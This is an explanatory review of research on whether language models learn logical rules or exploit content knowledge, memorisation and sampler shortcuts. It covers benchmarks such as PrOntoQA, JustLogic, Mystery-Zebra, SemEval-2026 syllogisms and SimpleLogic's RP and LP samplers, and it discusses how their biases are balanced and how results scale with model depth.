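Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, designed their test, PrOntoQA, to measure how much real-world knowledge helps. Each problem starts from an ontology, which here is a chain of categories such as cat, carnivore and mammal, some of them with properties. A program puts an individual into one category ("Fae is a cat") and moves up the chain for one, three or five steps. Each step is an application of modus ponens. (A successor, PrOntoQA-OOD, covers other inference rules.)

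There are three kinds of ontology. True ontologies use real categories in their correct order. False ones put real names in a random order, which leads to premises like "All mammals are cats". Fictional ones use invented names such as "wumpus", so a model has no facts about the categories to recall.

The researchers tested several versions of GPT-3 in September 2022, with eight solved examples in each prompt. Only one, an InstructGPT model called text-davinci-002, did better than chance. It was much more accurate with true ontologies than with fictional ones, and its accuracy with true ones did not fall when the proofs grew from three steps to five. It did only slightly worse with false ontologies than with fictional ones. Its accuracy with fictional ontologies dropped to chance on five-step problems that listed the premises in the reverse of the order used in the proof.

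Saparov and He conclude that the model relied heavily on real-world knowledge, which let it skip steps. This is plausible, but the test used only three true ontologies, all written by hand. If the program picked one at random for every example, about 96% of the prompts contained at least one solved example from the same ontology as the question. Some of the help they attribute to real-world knowledge may have come from those examples.

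Invented words keep a model from using what it knows about the categories, but they also make a problem harder to read. The model has to keep track of names it has rarely seen, and it may mix them up even if it can apply modus ponens. To find out where proofs went wrong, Saparov and He had InstructGPT write out its steps, then used a program to translate each one back into logic. On the five-step fictional problems, 93.2% of the steps were valid applications of the rule and 5.9% were invalid. The first mistake in a failed proof was most often a valid step in a useless direction, such as deriving that Fae is a mammal when the question was whether Fae is herbivorous. The written steps showed, as the final answers alone could not, that InstructGPT could apply modus ponens to invented categories but was bad at choosing which premise to use next.

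### Real sentences with the wrong truth values

Test premises can contradict common knowledge while still using familiar words. A solver that relies on memory will then often be wrong, whereas with invented words it would have to guess. The contradiction also adds a difficulty, because a model may fail if it does not treat a premise such as "all mammals are cats" as true within the problem. Reversing the usual puzzle convention, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, creates a similar conflict.

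Chen and colleagues built JustLogic from real sentences in a database of over a million. Their program combines seven forms of argument into proofs of up to seven inferences, then inserts random sentences from the database as the statements in each proof. In one problem, the premises are that either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark, and that each of these implies that fertilizers contain phosphorus. The solver has to conclude that fertilizers contain phosphorus. In other problems, the correct conclusion is that doors are not solids. The possible labels are True, False and Uncertain.

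Without the premises, GPT-4 scored 33.7%, almost exactly the 33.3% expected from guessing, so prior knowledge did not help on average. It could still have helped on some problems and hurt on others, so the researchers also compared problems whose conclusions are true in the real world with problems whose conclusions are false. They found no consistent difference across five models from 2024 and early 2025. Their prompt told the models to ignore prior knowledge, which may have helped them do so.

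JustLogic has a different leak. The query in a True or False problem is the argument's conclusion or its negation, so its content always appears in the premises. For Uncertain problems, the problem generator took a sentence from elsewhere in the database. It usually left that sentence plain, but nearly always wrapped the other queries in a phrase like "the claim that … holds true". Chen and colleagues wrote a simple program that uses these two regularities and does no reasoning. It scored 71.8% from the text alone and 79.6% when also given the symbol for each sentence. The higher score exceeds those of seven of the ten models they tested.

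Testing GPT-4 without the premises had not revealed this, because the model had no information about how the dataset was made. A basic word-count classifier trained on other JustLogic problems got 63.2% of the labels right from the query alone. The usual no-premises test therefore detects world knowledge but can miss regularities that a model would learn in training.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2026, scored 88.8% overall and 83.2% on the problems where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so the shortcut explains little of its success. Llama3-70B, released in 2024, fell from 64.6% to 49.1%. Eighteen people, who answered seven questions each, averaged 73.0% overall and 77.8% on the problems where the shortcut fails.

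### Bare symbols

Replacing whole statements with letters removes knowledge more thoroughly, but it also removes most of the English. Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Logic*, wrote each problem in their test, ContextHub, both with letters and in ordinary English. In one problem, the rule is "(vxkgr or caunc) → ybyz", ybyz is false, and the model must work out the value of caunc. In the geography version, the rule is that an area has tall, steep mountains if it has experienced significant uplift or if powerful erosion has shaped it. The area has no such mountains, and the model must work out whether powerful erosion has shaped it.

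The answer to both is no. But erosion also flattens land, so anyone who knows this may hesitate to give the logically correct answer in the geography version. Real-world wording can therefore hinder reasoning as well as help it.

The table gives F1 scores (0 to 100) for problems that go from given facts to a conclusion. The ranges cover nine subject areas.

| Model | Easiest level, symbols | Easiest level, real-world wording | Hardest level, symbols | Hardest level, real-world wording |
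|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 34.2 | 30.3–43.8 | 30.4 | 32.9–35.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3 | 76.3–90.0 | 45.1 | 44.0–55.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 100.0 | 71.9–86.5 | 76.9 | 44.6–54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 67.4–89.5 | 83.5 | 39.8–52.9 |

The two large models did far better with symbols than with worded problems, the opposite of what Saparov and He found when they replaced real categories with invented ones. But PrOntoQA's invented categories still appear in English sentences, while ContextHub's symbols come with the logical structure already marked by brackets and arrows. GPT-4o could start calculating at once with the symbols, but in the worded version it first had to work out the structure. Faulty wording explains only a small part of the gap. A language model wrote the worded versions, and when people checked a sample, over 96% matched the original logic even at the hardest level.

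A high score on symbolic problems is good evidence that a model can do the logic once someone has formalised the problem, but much weaker evidence that it will apply the same rule to ordinary sentences.

Hua and colleagues also fine-tuned four models, either on 1,280 symbol problems or on 1,280 worded ones. Training on symbols improved scores on symbols but carried over poorly to real-world wording, while training on worded problems helped with both. However, according to the first version of the paper (Hua, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the whole benchmark contains only 1,280 symbol problems, so the symbol-trained models had apparently trained on the same problems used to test them. Their good scores on symbols could therefore come from recalling those problems rather than from learning a rule with a narrow range. The worded training problems came from the same 256 logical templates as the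 test problems, so most of the test had new wording but familiar logic.

### A famous puzzle under other names

Changing the vocabulary can also reveal whether a model remembers a particular puzzle. The "Zebra" and "Einstein" puzzles are widely available online, along with their solutions. The solver gets clues such as "the dog owner drinks coffee" and fills in a grid with five rows (pets, drinks, colours and so on) and five columns.

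Beyer and Reed (2025) present the *Mystery-Zebra* benchmark in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*. Each puzzle has 19 variants with the same logic. Some replace one to five categories, for example drinks with hobbies. Others keep the categories and change only the items, for example yellow to azure. This resembles Mystery Blocksworld, which renames the actions in a planning problem. The score is the share of grid cells filled in correctly, and placing the items at random within their rows gives 0.2 on average.

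GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini solved the original Einstein puzzle almost perfectly, but their scores fell to nearly 0.2 when all five categories were new, and also when only the items changed. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, still did well with two new categories but did worse with more. On the Zebra puzzle, R1 was the only model to score significantly above 0.2 with more than two new categories.

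This is strong evidence of recall, because the logic stayed the same and words like "azure" are not hard to understand. But most of the models did better on the Zebra puzzle with reworded clues than with the version found online, so they had not simply memorised the text. They probably associated the familiar items with the published solution.

The models may still have had useful rules despite the drop, because a five-by-five puzzle takes many steps and a model that handles each clue correctly may still lose track. Beyer and Reed also generated 4,250 new puzzles, whose solutions the models could not have recalled. Llama 3.3-70B, the best of the six models they tested on these, filled in 57% of the cells on puzzles with the simplest clues and 31% on those with the hardest. GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores on queues of 1,024 people suggest that newer models can keep track of far more, although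 queues are simpler problems.

### A perfect score on 256 forms

SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, made content effects the subject of Task 11 in 2026. Participants had to build systems that judge whether syllogisms are valid, regardless of plausibility. The training set contains 960 English examples. One has a true conclusion that does not follow from its premises: not all canines are fish, and no fish are mammals, so every canine is a mammal.

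The organisers measured the content effect by averaging two kinds of difference in accuracy, between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility and between plausible and implausible arguments of equal validity. If the absolute differences are used, a system that judges only by plausibility scores 100, the maximum. But a system that always answers "valid" scores 50, although it ignores content. The measure therefore combines a bias towards plausible conclusions with a preference for one answer.

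*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a paper from one of the teams, gives the formula for the final score:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

This is a very steep penalty. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 100 for English. In the multilingual part, one version of the system scored only 58.05, with an accuracy of 99.48% and a content effect of 1.04. The published percentages fit a test of 192 arguments, so a single mistake lowered the score from 100 to 58.05.

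Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on syllogisms from a generator they wrote. For the English part, they trained it on about 23,500 examples, some with nonsense words in place of real nouns. Even without special measures against bias, the model reached 100% accuracy on that part. In the multilingual part, the model without these measures scored 91.15% with a content effect of 8.29, and further measures raised accuracy to 100%. In the team's comparisons, adding nonsense words reduced the number of mistakes from three to one in two cases and increased it from one to two in another. These differences are too small to show whether the words helped a great deal, as the team believes.

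In *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) also replaced real-world terms with placeholders in training. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 96.34% on the English part of the task.

Content effects can therefore be trained away, at least for syllogisms. It is less clear whether the trained models have learned logic, because there are so few forms of syllogism. Each of the three sentences has one of four types ("all", "no", "some" or "some … not"), and the terms can be arranged in four ways, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 forms. Only 24 of them are valid in classical logic. The system in Fu, He and colleagues (2026), *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, got a perfect score by identifying the form of each argument and looking it up in a table of those 24. Shaikh and colleagues' generator covers all 256 forms, so their model could have memorised an equivalent table.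 In that case, the model would be free of content effects but would still have no general rule to apply to a longer argument.

### New items, new samplers and new rules

When a test set leaks into training data, its designers can generate another one, but a model may still have practised on problems from the same generator. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk for JustLogic. Its generator is public, so developers could train a model on its sentence templates and typical proofs, and testing the model on new problems would not reveal this. The SemEval teams openly trained on generated syllogisms, which the competition rules allowed. Invented words also stop being new when a test becomes popular. "Wumpus", for example, has been in public PrOntoQA problems since 2022.

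It therefore matters which part of a problem is new. A syllogism about pelicans and teapots may be new to a model that has trained on hundreds of others with the same form. If the model solves it, we can rule out recall of that particular problem, but the model could still be relying on a memorised table of forms.

A new sampler for JustLogic could, for instance, take the Uncertain queries from sentences that appear in the premises. The labels would still be correct, but overlap between the query and the premises would no longer reveal them. A model that had learned to rely on this overlap would do worse, while one that worked through the argument should be largely unaffected.

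The hardest test to arrange is one on a rule the model has never seen. Researchers could fine-tune a model on six of JustLogic's seven argument forms and test it on the seventh, but a general-purpose model has almost certainly been trained on examples of all seven already. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they added premises with "and" to their generator, a form that was new to JustLogic but hardly new to the models. On average, six models' accuracy on these problems differed by only one percentage point from their accuracy on equally long problems without "and", which is within the margin of error.

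The surest way to test a new rule is therefore to make one up.

### A control with no rule to learn

A model fine-tuned on examples of an invented rule may get some unseen cases right because it has learned the rule, or because it has learned roughly what the answers look like and made a few lucky guesses. To tell these apart, researchers can train a second model on the same questions with answers that follow no rule. This model can also memorise its training examples, but it has no rule to learn and apply to unseen cases.

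Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning*, describe software for running this kind of experiment on small language models. Their example uses arithmetic rather than deduction, with the 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9 split into 57 for training and 24 held out. Under the invented rule, the answer is the correct sum plus 18, so 5 + 3 gives 26. For the control model, the program adds a random number between 1 and 18 to each sum and keeps that answer fixed throughout. The control model could not work out the 24 held-out answers from the 57 training answers.

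The researchers then count how many held-out answers each model gets right and compare the counts with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that a difference this large would arise by chance. With only 24 cases, the difference has to be large to reach the usual 5% significance level. If the control model gets 2 right, the rule-trained model needs at least 8. The manual explains the method but reports no results.

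The control is not perfectly matched, and the mismatch slightly favours the rule-trained model. Answers under the rule run from 20 to 36 and cluster around 28, while the control's can range from 3 to 36. Under the rule, a model that always answered 28 would get 9 of the 81 sums right, or 11%. In the control, no single answer would be expected to score above about 6%.

Adding 18 is also easy for a model that can already add. Marques and colleagues point out that such a model could follow the rule on unseen sums without learning anything about rules in general. They therefore include a rule that ordinary arithmetic does not suggest: add 18 if the first number is at least as large as the second, and 9 otherwise. Under this rule, 5 + 3 gives 26 and 3 + 5 gives 17. The control uses the same answers, shuffled among the sums, so overall the two sets of answers are equally easy to guess.

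Shuffling the labels would work for deduction problems too. One model would train on the correct labels and the other on the same labels in random order. Guessing between True and False would give either model about half of the held-out problems right, so the test would need many more than 24 of them.

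## Changing how the problems are sampled

Changing the sampler changes only how often each kind of problem appears, not the test's words or logic, so a model that has learned one sampler's regularities may do much worse on problems from another. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues trained a BERT model that got 95.5% of the deepest problems right when they came from its own training sampler, but only 57.3% when they came from a different one. They concluded that BERT had not learned to reason, and that cleaning the training data well enough to fix this was impractical. Later work has confirmed the failure but has also found better ways to fix the data.

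SimpleLogic, their problem space, is easy on purpose. Its fixed templates and meaningless adjectives remove most of the difficulties with wording and prior knowledge, and no problem has more than 30 adjectives or six steps of proof. The space is still far too large to memorise. Van den Broeck (2023), one of the researchers, put its size at about 10³⁶⁰ problems in a talk called *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?*

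### A BERT with hand-picked weights

Zhang and colleagues built a BERT by hand to solve all of these problems. Each of its layers between the first and the last carries out one pass of forward chaining.

BERT represents each word or punctuation mark as a long list of numbers. In the hand-built version, the first layer stores each rule in one such list, with slots for three conditions and a conclusion. Each of the four slots holds a code for an adjective and a truth value, which is 1 if the adjective is proved and 0 if not. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy conditions that are always true, and a fact becomes a rule whose conditions are all dummies.

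In the layers that follow, attention (the part of a Transformer that moves information between words) compares each condition with every conclusion in the problem and copies the truth value of a match. The copy is slightly blurred. A proved condition receives a value between 0.8 and 1, and an unproved one receives a value between 0 and 0.2. The rest of the layer adds up the three values to get s, and sets the truth value of the rule's conclusion to

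10 × [max(s − 2.3, 0) − max(s − 2.4, 0)]

If all three conditions are proved, s is at least 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and the formula gives exactly 1. If even one is unproved, s is at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 and the formula gives 0.

In the small theory, the rule "B gives E" has one real condition, which matches the fact B, and two dummies. E therefore becomes true in the first reasoning layer, as does F. D stays at 0 because A matches nothing proved. One layer reads the problem and the last gives the query's truth value, so a BERT with n layers can do n − 2 steps. With 12 layers it can do 10, four more than SimpleLogic requires.

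So if a trained BERT fails on SimpleLogic, lack of capacity is not the reason. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

### Starting from the rules or from the answers

Rule-Priority (RP) draws the premises first. It picks the number of adjectives, facts and rules at random, then fills in the facts and rules at random. Suppose it draws six adjectives (A to F), two facts (B and C) and three rules ("A and B give D", "B gives E" and "B and C give F"). Forward chaining then labels B, C, E and F True and A and D False, and the sampler chooses one of the six adjectives as the query.

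Label-Priority (LP) chooses the answers first. Suppose it makes B, C, E and F True and A and D False. It arranges the letters in layers, say A, B and C at the bottom and D, E and F on top. The True letters in the bottom layer, B and C, become the facts. Each letter in the top layer gets a rule whose conditions come from the layer below and share its label, such as "B gives E", "B and C give F" and "A gives D". The sampler then adds random rules, such as "A and B give D", but rejects any that would prove a False letter, such as "C gives D".

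This produces the small theory with one extra rule, "A gives D". The difference is typical of the two samplers. Under LP, every False letter above the bottom layer has a rule that leads to it and fails only because the conditions are False. Under RP, a False letter may have no such rule. A model trained on RP problems can therefore get many answers right by counting the rules that end in the query, but this trick is much less useful on LP problems. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) found that the correlation between this count and the label True was 0.486 in their RP problems and 0.090 in their LP problems.

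### The cross-tests

Zhang and colleagues drew 80,000 problems at each depth from 0 to 6 with each sampler. They trained one BERT on RP, one on LP and one on a mixture of the two. They also tested the model trained on the mixture on LP*, a slightly altered LP in which queries tend to have more alternative proofs. The table shows accuracy in per cent at each proof depth.

| Proof depth | Trained on RP, tested on RP | Trained on RP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on RP | Trained on both, tested on both | Trained on both, tested on LP* |
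|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

Training on both samplers did not solve the problem: accuracy at depth 6 still fell to 55.2% after a small change to one of them. Zhang and colleagues argue that the correct procedure is the same for every sampler, so a model that fails on a new sampler cannot have learned that procedure.

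This argument is strongest for the BERT trained on LP. Its accuracy on RP problems fell to 53.0% at depth 2, then rose to 69.2% at depth 6. A model that applied the rule correctly but could only chain a limited number of steps would not do better on longer proofs. The RP-trained BERT, by contrast, was almost perfect on LP problems up to depth 2 and got steadily worse after that, as we would expect if it had learned to chain a few steps and relied on other clues for the rest. "Has not learned to reason" is too sweeping for this model, although it clearly lacked a procedure that worked for all six steps.

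Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the experiment with the same settings and found the same pattern, but some of the numbers differed. Their RP-trained BERT scored 50.0% on LP at depth 6, compared with 57.3% in the original, and their LP-trained BERT scored 92.5% on one-step RP problems, compared with 66.9%. The failure on deeper problems is therefore well supported, but we shouldn't read much into any single figure. They also noticed that False queries become more common as depth increases, so a model could beat 50% on the deepest problems by answering False more often.

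### Why more rules mean more True answers

The number of rules is a clue because entailment is monotonic, meaning that new premises never stop an old conclusion from following, though they may allow new ones. If we add "C gives A" to the small theory, for example, E remains provable and D becomes provable too. (This doesn't hold for closed-world tests with negative conditions, where proving A can undo a conclusion that depended on "not A". SimpleLogic has no such rules.)

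The share of RP queries that are True rises sharply with the number of rules, from 49.9% among problems with 38 rules to 92.7% among those with 80. The number of facts has the same kind of effect, since a fact is a rule without conditions.

Less obvious properties also help predict the answer. Zhang and colleagues define the branching factor as the average number of adjectives per premise, counting one for each fact. In the small theory, the two facts have one adjective each and the three rules have three, two and three, so the branching factor is 10/5 = 2. A rule with more conditions is harder to satisfy, and in their RP data the answer is True less often when the branching factor is higher. A model can also combine such properties in more ways than anyone can list.

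Zhang and colleagues call these features inherent to logical reasoning problems. They do appear by default, even if the designer makes no mistake, but a dataset need not have them. Monotonicity concerns the effect of adding a premise to one problem, while a correlation across many problems also depends on how the sampler chose them. Sanyal and colleagues, who adapted LP for RobustLR, used negation to get around part of the difficulty. A theory that proves "Erin is kind" can supply that statement as a True query and "Erin is not kind" as a False one, so the number of rules cannot help a model choose between True and False. For Unknown queries, they generated extra theories and discarded those with lopsided labels.

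### The price of balancing a feature

Throwing out problems is also how Zhang and colleagues removed the number of rules as a clue, and it is easy to work out the cost. Suppose a sampler produces N problems with a certain number of rules, and a share p of them are True. To balance the labels, a designer keeps all the problems with the rarer label and equally many with the commoner one. That leaves 2N × min(p, 1 − p) problems. To end up with N again, the designer has to start with k times as many, where k × 2 × min(p, 1 − p) = 1, so

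k = 0.5 / min(p, 1 − p)

For problems with 80 rules, p is 0.927. Balancing cuts the 2,322 problems of this size to 339, so k is about 6.8. The size with the most uneven labels determines how many problems must be generated for the whole dataset, because balancing should leave every size as common as it was before. Zhang and colleagues balanced the labels for problems with up to 80 rules, which covers 90% of RP. This meant generating 5.6 million problems, ten times as many as they kept, which took 20 hours on a 40-core processor. They estimated that going up to 110 rules would mean generating over 100 times as many problems as they kept, and would take 200 hours.

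Combining features makes the labels more lopsided still. Here is what happens for one combination of values:

| RP problems with | Share True (p) | k |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 0.908 | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and a branching factor of 2.65–2.75 | 0.975 | 20.0 |
| 15 facts, a branching factor of 2.65–2.75 and 58 rules | 0.991 | 55.6 |

The formula reproduces these values of k, apart from rounding (0.5 / 0.092 is 5.4, so the published 5.5 presumably comes from an unrounded share). Other combinations may be worse, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing many features jointly is computationally infeasible. But the formula applies only to drawing problems blindly and discarding most of them. A designer who edits a problem so that its label changes can get a balanced pair from a single draw.

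A BERT trained on RP problems balanced only for the number of rules scored 68.1% on LP at depth 6, up from 57.3%. In the replication by Enström and colleagues, the same change raised accuracy from 50.0% to 57.2%. So the number of rules was part of the problem, but balancing it closed only a little over a quarter of the original gap between RP and LP.

A further test shows that the original BERT used this clue. At depth 6, its accuracy fell from 95.5% on ordinary RP problems to 88.3% on balanced ones. Zhang and colleagues believe that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this drop. But some of it probably occurs because balancing favours unusual problems, such as False queries with 80 rules, which may be harder for any model. The BERT trained on balanced problems also did slightly worse on them, scoring 94.4% compared with 97.0% on ordinary RP.

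### Learning one step at a time

What a model is trained to output matters as well as the problems it is trained on. Enström and colleagues kept the SimpleLogic samplers but trained BART, a text generator of about BERT's size, to name the next rule that applies. A conventional program then applied the rule, added its conclusion to the facts and passed the updated problem back to BART. They repeated this until BART answered True or False.

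With this method, every combination of training and test sampler gave an overall accuracy above 99.8%, and the lowest score at any single depth was 99.25%. BART models trained to write the whole proof at once again transferred poorly between samplers, and a version trained on RP scored only 75.2% on LP.

A likely reason is that the number of rules helps a lot in predicting the final label but hardly at all in choosing which rule to apply next, so the shortcut no longer helps the model during training. The program also helps by keeping track of what has been proved and getting another suggestion from BART if a rule does not apply, though BART suggested an inapplicable rule in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 proofs. Its more common mistake was to name a rule that didn't exist, usually by leaving out a condition or by writing "courageous" where the problem had "fearless".

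This is good evidence that a small network can learn to apply modus ponens reliably from problems drawn from one sampler. It does not show whether a network can learn to do all the steps internally and answer at once, as Zhang and colleagues required BERT to do.

### A leftover shortcut and near-identical pairs

Vompa and Tammet studied that question with a much simpler setup. They replaced the English with symbols and marked each one as part of a fact, a condition, a conclusion or the query, so the model did not have to learn to parse English. They trained small Transformers from scratch on RP problems up to depth 6 and tested them on LP and LP*.

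Vompa and Tammet found a shortcut that earlier balancing had missed. SimpleLogic measures the depth of a False query by how far a backward search from the query gets before it fails. Even when True and False queries are balanced at each depth, the number of forward-chaining passes can still be a clue to the answer. A True query at depth 6 requires a theory in which forward chaining keeps proving new statements for at least six passes, but a False query with a backward depth of 6 does not. In random problems forward chaining usually stops early, so a model could answer True whenever it runs long. Vompa and Tammet removed this clue by measuring the depth of False problems as the number of forward passes until nothing new can be proved, and balancing on that.

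Next, they generated a partner for each training problem, with the opposite label but nearly the same statistics. In the small theory, for example, we can make D provable by changing "A and B give D" to "B and C give D". The numbers of facts, rules, conditions and appearances of D stay the same. Their program makes such changes automatically. To make a query provable, it adds a rule that completes a proof and deletes another rule with the same conclusion. To make a query unprovable in RP, it removes rules or facts until the proof breaks, and usually adds harmless replacements.

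The partners have roughly the reverse correlations, so the correlations in the two halves of the dataset largely cancel out. The table gives each feature's correlation with the label True before and after adding the partners.

| Feature | RP before | RP after | LP before | LP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | 0.019 | 0.416 | 0.004 |
| Number of facts | 0.123 | 0.030 | −0.171 | 0.001 |
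| Rules per fact | −0.139 | −0.100 | 0.437 | 0.003 |
| Mentions of the query | 0.431 | 0.078 | −0.068 | −0.026 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | 0.131 | 0.090 | −0.022 |
| Branching factor | 0.082 | −0.021 | 0.102 | −0.003 |

The "before" columns help to explain the cross-tests of 2022. More facts make True more likely in RP and less likely in LP, and the number of rules per fact also correlates with the label in opposite directions. Problems from the other sampler will therefore mislead a model that relies on either feature. The branching factor has a slight positive correlation here, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a negative one. The difference may arise because Vompa and Tammet balanced their problems by depth.

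Low correlations rule out only simple trends, so the data may still contain more complicated ones that a Transformer can learn. Vompa and Tammet point out that a model might even learn to tell original problems from edited ones, then use the old clue on the originals and its reverse on the edited ones.

### Combining direct answers with written steps

Vompa and Tammet also let every symbol in the problem attend to every other, as BERT does, because under the usual left-to-right attention a rule cannot attend to facts that come after it. They trained each model on text in which each problem is followed by a direct answer and then a written forward-chaining proof. The model has no access to the proof when it gives the direct answer, so it cannot copy from it. But the same weights have to produce both, which encourages the model to use the proof's steps internally when it answers directly.

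The researchers trained 8-layer models with all 16 combinations of these changes and an optional feed-forward block. The table shows how many percentage points each one added to the accuracy of direct answers on LP problems with up to 30 symbols. The margins are standard deviations of the gain across pairs of models that differ only in that change, so they show how much the gain depends on the other changes.

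| Change | Depth 0–6 | Depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on written proofs as well | 18.9 ± 8.4 | 5.3 ± 4.6 |
| Seeing the whole problem at once | 8.4 ± 7.1 | 2.8 ± 2.5 |
| Near-identical pairs, with written proofs | 7.1 ± 3.0 | 9.2 ± 2.3 |
| Near-identical pairs, without written proofs | −0.6 ± 7.8 | 2.2 ± 2.0 |
| Feed-forward block | −2.4 ± 5.7 | −0.9 ± 2.4 |

Without any of the changes, the model scored 87.9% on RP and 56.8% on LP, similar to the 2022 BERT. With written proofs, full visibility and pairs, it scored 98.4% on RP and 85.7% on LP.

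The pairs helped reliably only when the model also trained on written proofs. Without the proofs, they lowered accuracy on RP itself by 27.5 ± 14.6 points. Vompa and Tammet suggest that the shortcut had been the only thing these models could learn, so removing it left them with nothing to base their answers on. Since pairs double the training data, the researchers also compared training with and without pairs on equal amounts of data. Over three runs, pairs still raised accuracy on LP from 76.9% to 85.1%, although the gain varied a lot between runs.

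### From 8 layers to 128

Adding layers closed most of the remaining gap. These are the accuracies on LP problems with up to 30 symbols, in per cent:

| Layers | Direct, depth 0–6 | Written steps, depth 0–6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | Written steps, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
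| 96 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 77.8 | 96.0 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

With 48 or more layers, models that answered directly scored within one point of those that wrote out their steps, at every problem depth they had trained on. Zhang and colleagues' hand-built BERT would need only eight layers for six steps, and Vompa and Tammet don't have a full explanation for the difference. Reusing one layer eight times, which resembles the hand-built solution, raised accuracy on LP to 95.9% when the layer included a feed-forward block, compared with 89.1% for eight separate layers of the same kind. So part of the difficulty may be that an ordinary Transformer has to learn the same step again in every layer.

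On LP problems deeper than 6, direct answers were less accurate than answers with written steps. Even the 128-layer model got 93.2% right when it answered directly, compared with 98.3% when it wrote out its steps. The 96-layer model got only 77.8% right when it answered directly, which suggests that results at these depths vary a good deal from one model to the next. With up to 60 symbols, the 128-layer model's scores fell to 78.0% for direct answers and 83.0% with written steps. On RP, the sampler used in training, the largest model did better without written steps on the deeper problems with up to 60 symbols (88.9% compared with 81.0%). Direct answering is therefore weakest when both the depth and the sampler are new.

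Vompa and Tammet then looked for signs of forward chaining inside the models. They rotated each layer's activations to line up with those of the final layer, then applied the model's own output weights for "provable" and "unprovable" for every symbol in the problem as well as the query. If a model works forwards from the facts, intermediate conclusions should become readable as provable from layer to layer. The intermediate conclusions did become readable, and the readings matched the logic program's answers better in models with more layers.

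In an 8-layer model, the number of layers needed to settle on an answer depended on how many conditions each rule had. With three conditions per rule, the model needed about as many layers as the proof had steps, which fits forward chaining. With one condition per rule, about three layers were enough for six steps. The model may have been merging rules, for example turning "A gives B" and "B gives C" into "A gives C", which can double the number of steps covered with each additional layer. Both methods are logically valid. The researchers did not alter the intermediate conclusions to see if the answer changed, so these readings show that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it to reach its answer.

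### Why some training problems teach the rule

*Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) reported that random sampling of training problems could harm a model's robustness almost as much as deliberately biased sampling, and that training on hard problems helped the model handle problems of other sizes.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied the related task of deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. They proved that a simplified Transformer with L layers can handle paths of up to 3^L links. Training on graphs within this limit strengthens the weights used to follow links, while training on graphs beyond it strengthens the shortcut of answering yes if both points have many links.

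In one experiment, researchers trained an ordinary two-layer Transformer on random networks of 20 points. It was almost perfect on new random networks but failed on nearly all networks made of two separate chains of ten points. The longest path in such a chain has nine links, which is within the theoretical limit of 3² for two layers. When the researchers trained only on networks within the limit, the models learned the correct method. Problems exceeding the theoretical limit can't be the whole explanation for BERT, whose limit of ten steps was well above the six it needed. But a trained model's limit may be much lower than perfect weights would allow.

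Simple examples also matter for models that write out their steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that rewarding a model only for correct final answers can teach it to reason step by step if the training data include enough simple problems.

### How the 2022 conclusion has held up

Vompa and Tammet show that removing several features at once is feasible in practice, contrary to an earlier claim. After they added the partners, none of the ten features they measured had a correlation with the label above 0.131 in either direction. Generating new partners for all 15 rounds of training took about 12 hours on 20 processor cores, less than Zhang and colleagues had needed for the number of rules alone. They also show that a network trained on one sampler can directly answer problems from others with almost no errors, at least up to the depth it trained on.

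Vompa and Tammet's results don't show that labels alone are enough, because their best models also learned from complete proofs, whereas Zhang and colleagues' BERT learned only from True and False labels. Without the proofs, extra layers did not help. Accuracy on LP was 65.6% with 8 layers, 53.9% with 16 and 61.6% with 32. This supports Van den Broeck, who said in 2023 that bigger Transformers would not solve the problem because the existing ones were already 99% accurate. Once a model gets nearly every training problem right, training does little to replace a shortcut with the correct method, however large the model is.

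A near-perfect result on new problems from the training sampler is still weak evidence that a model has learned the rule, and success on a second sampler rules out only the shortcuts that sampler disrupts. LP and LP* had been public for years when Vompa and Tammet designed their training data, so a sampler with different regularities might still expose a weakness. A new sampler also doesn't test whether a model can handle combinations of rules held out of training. Researchers still generate training problems in much the same way as RP, for example in *To See the Unseen* (2026), which adds written forward-chaining steps.

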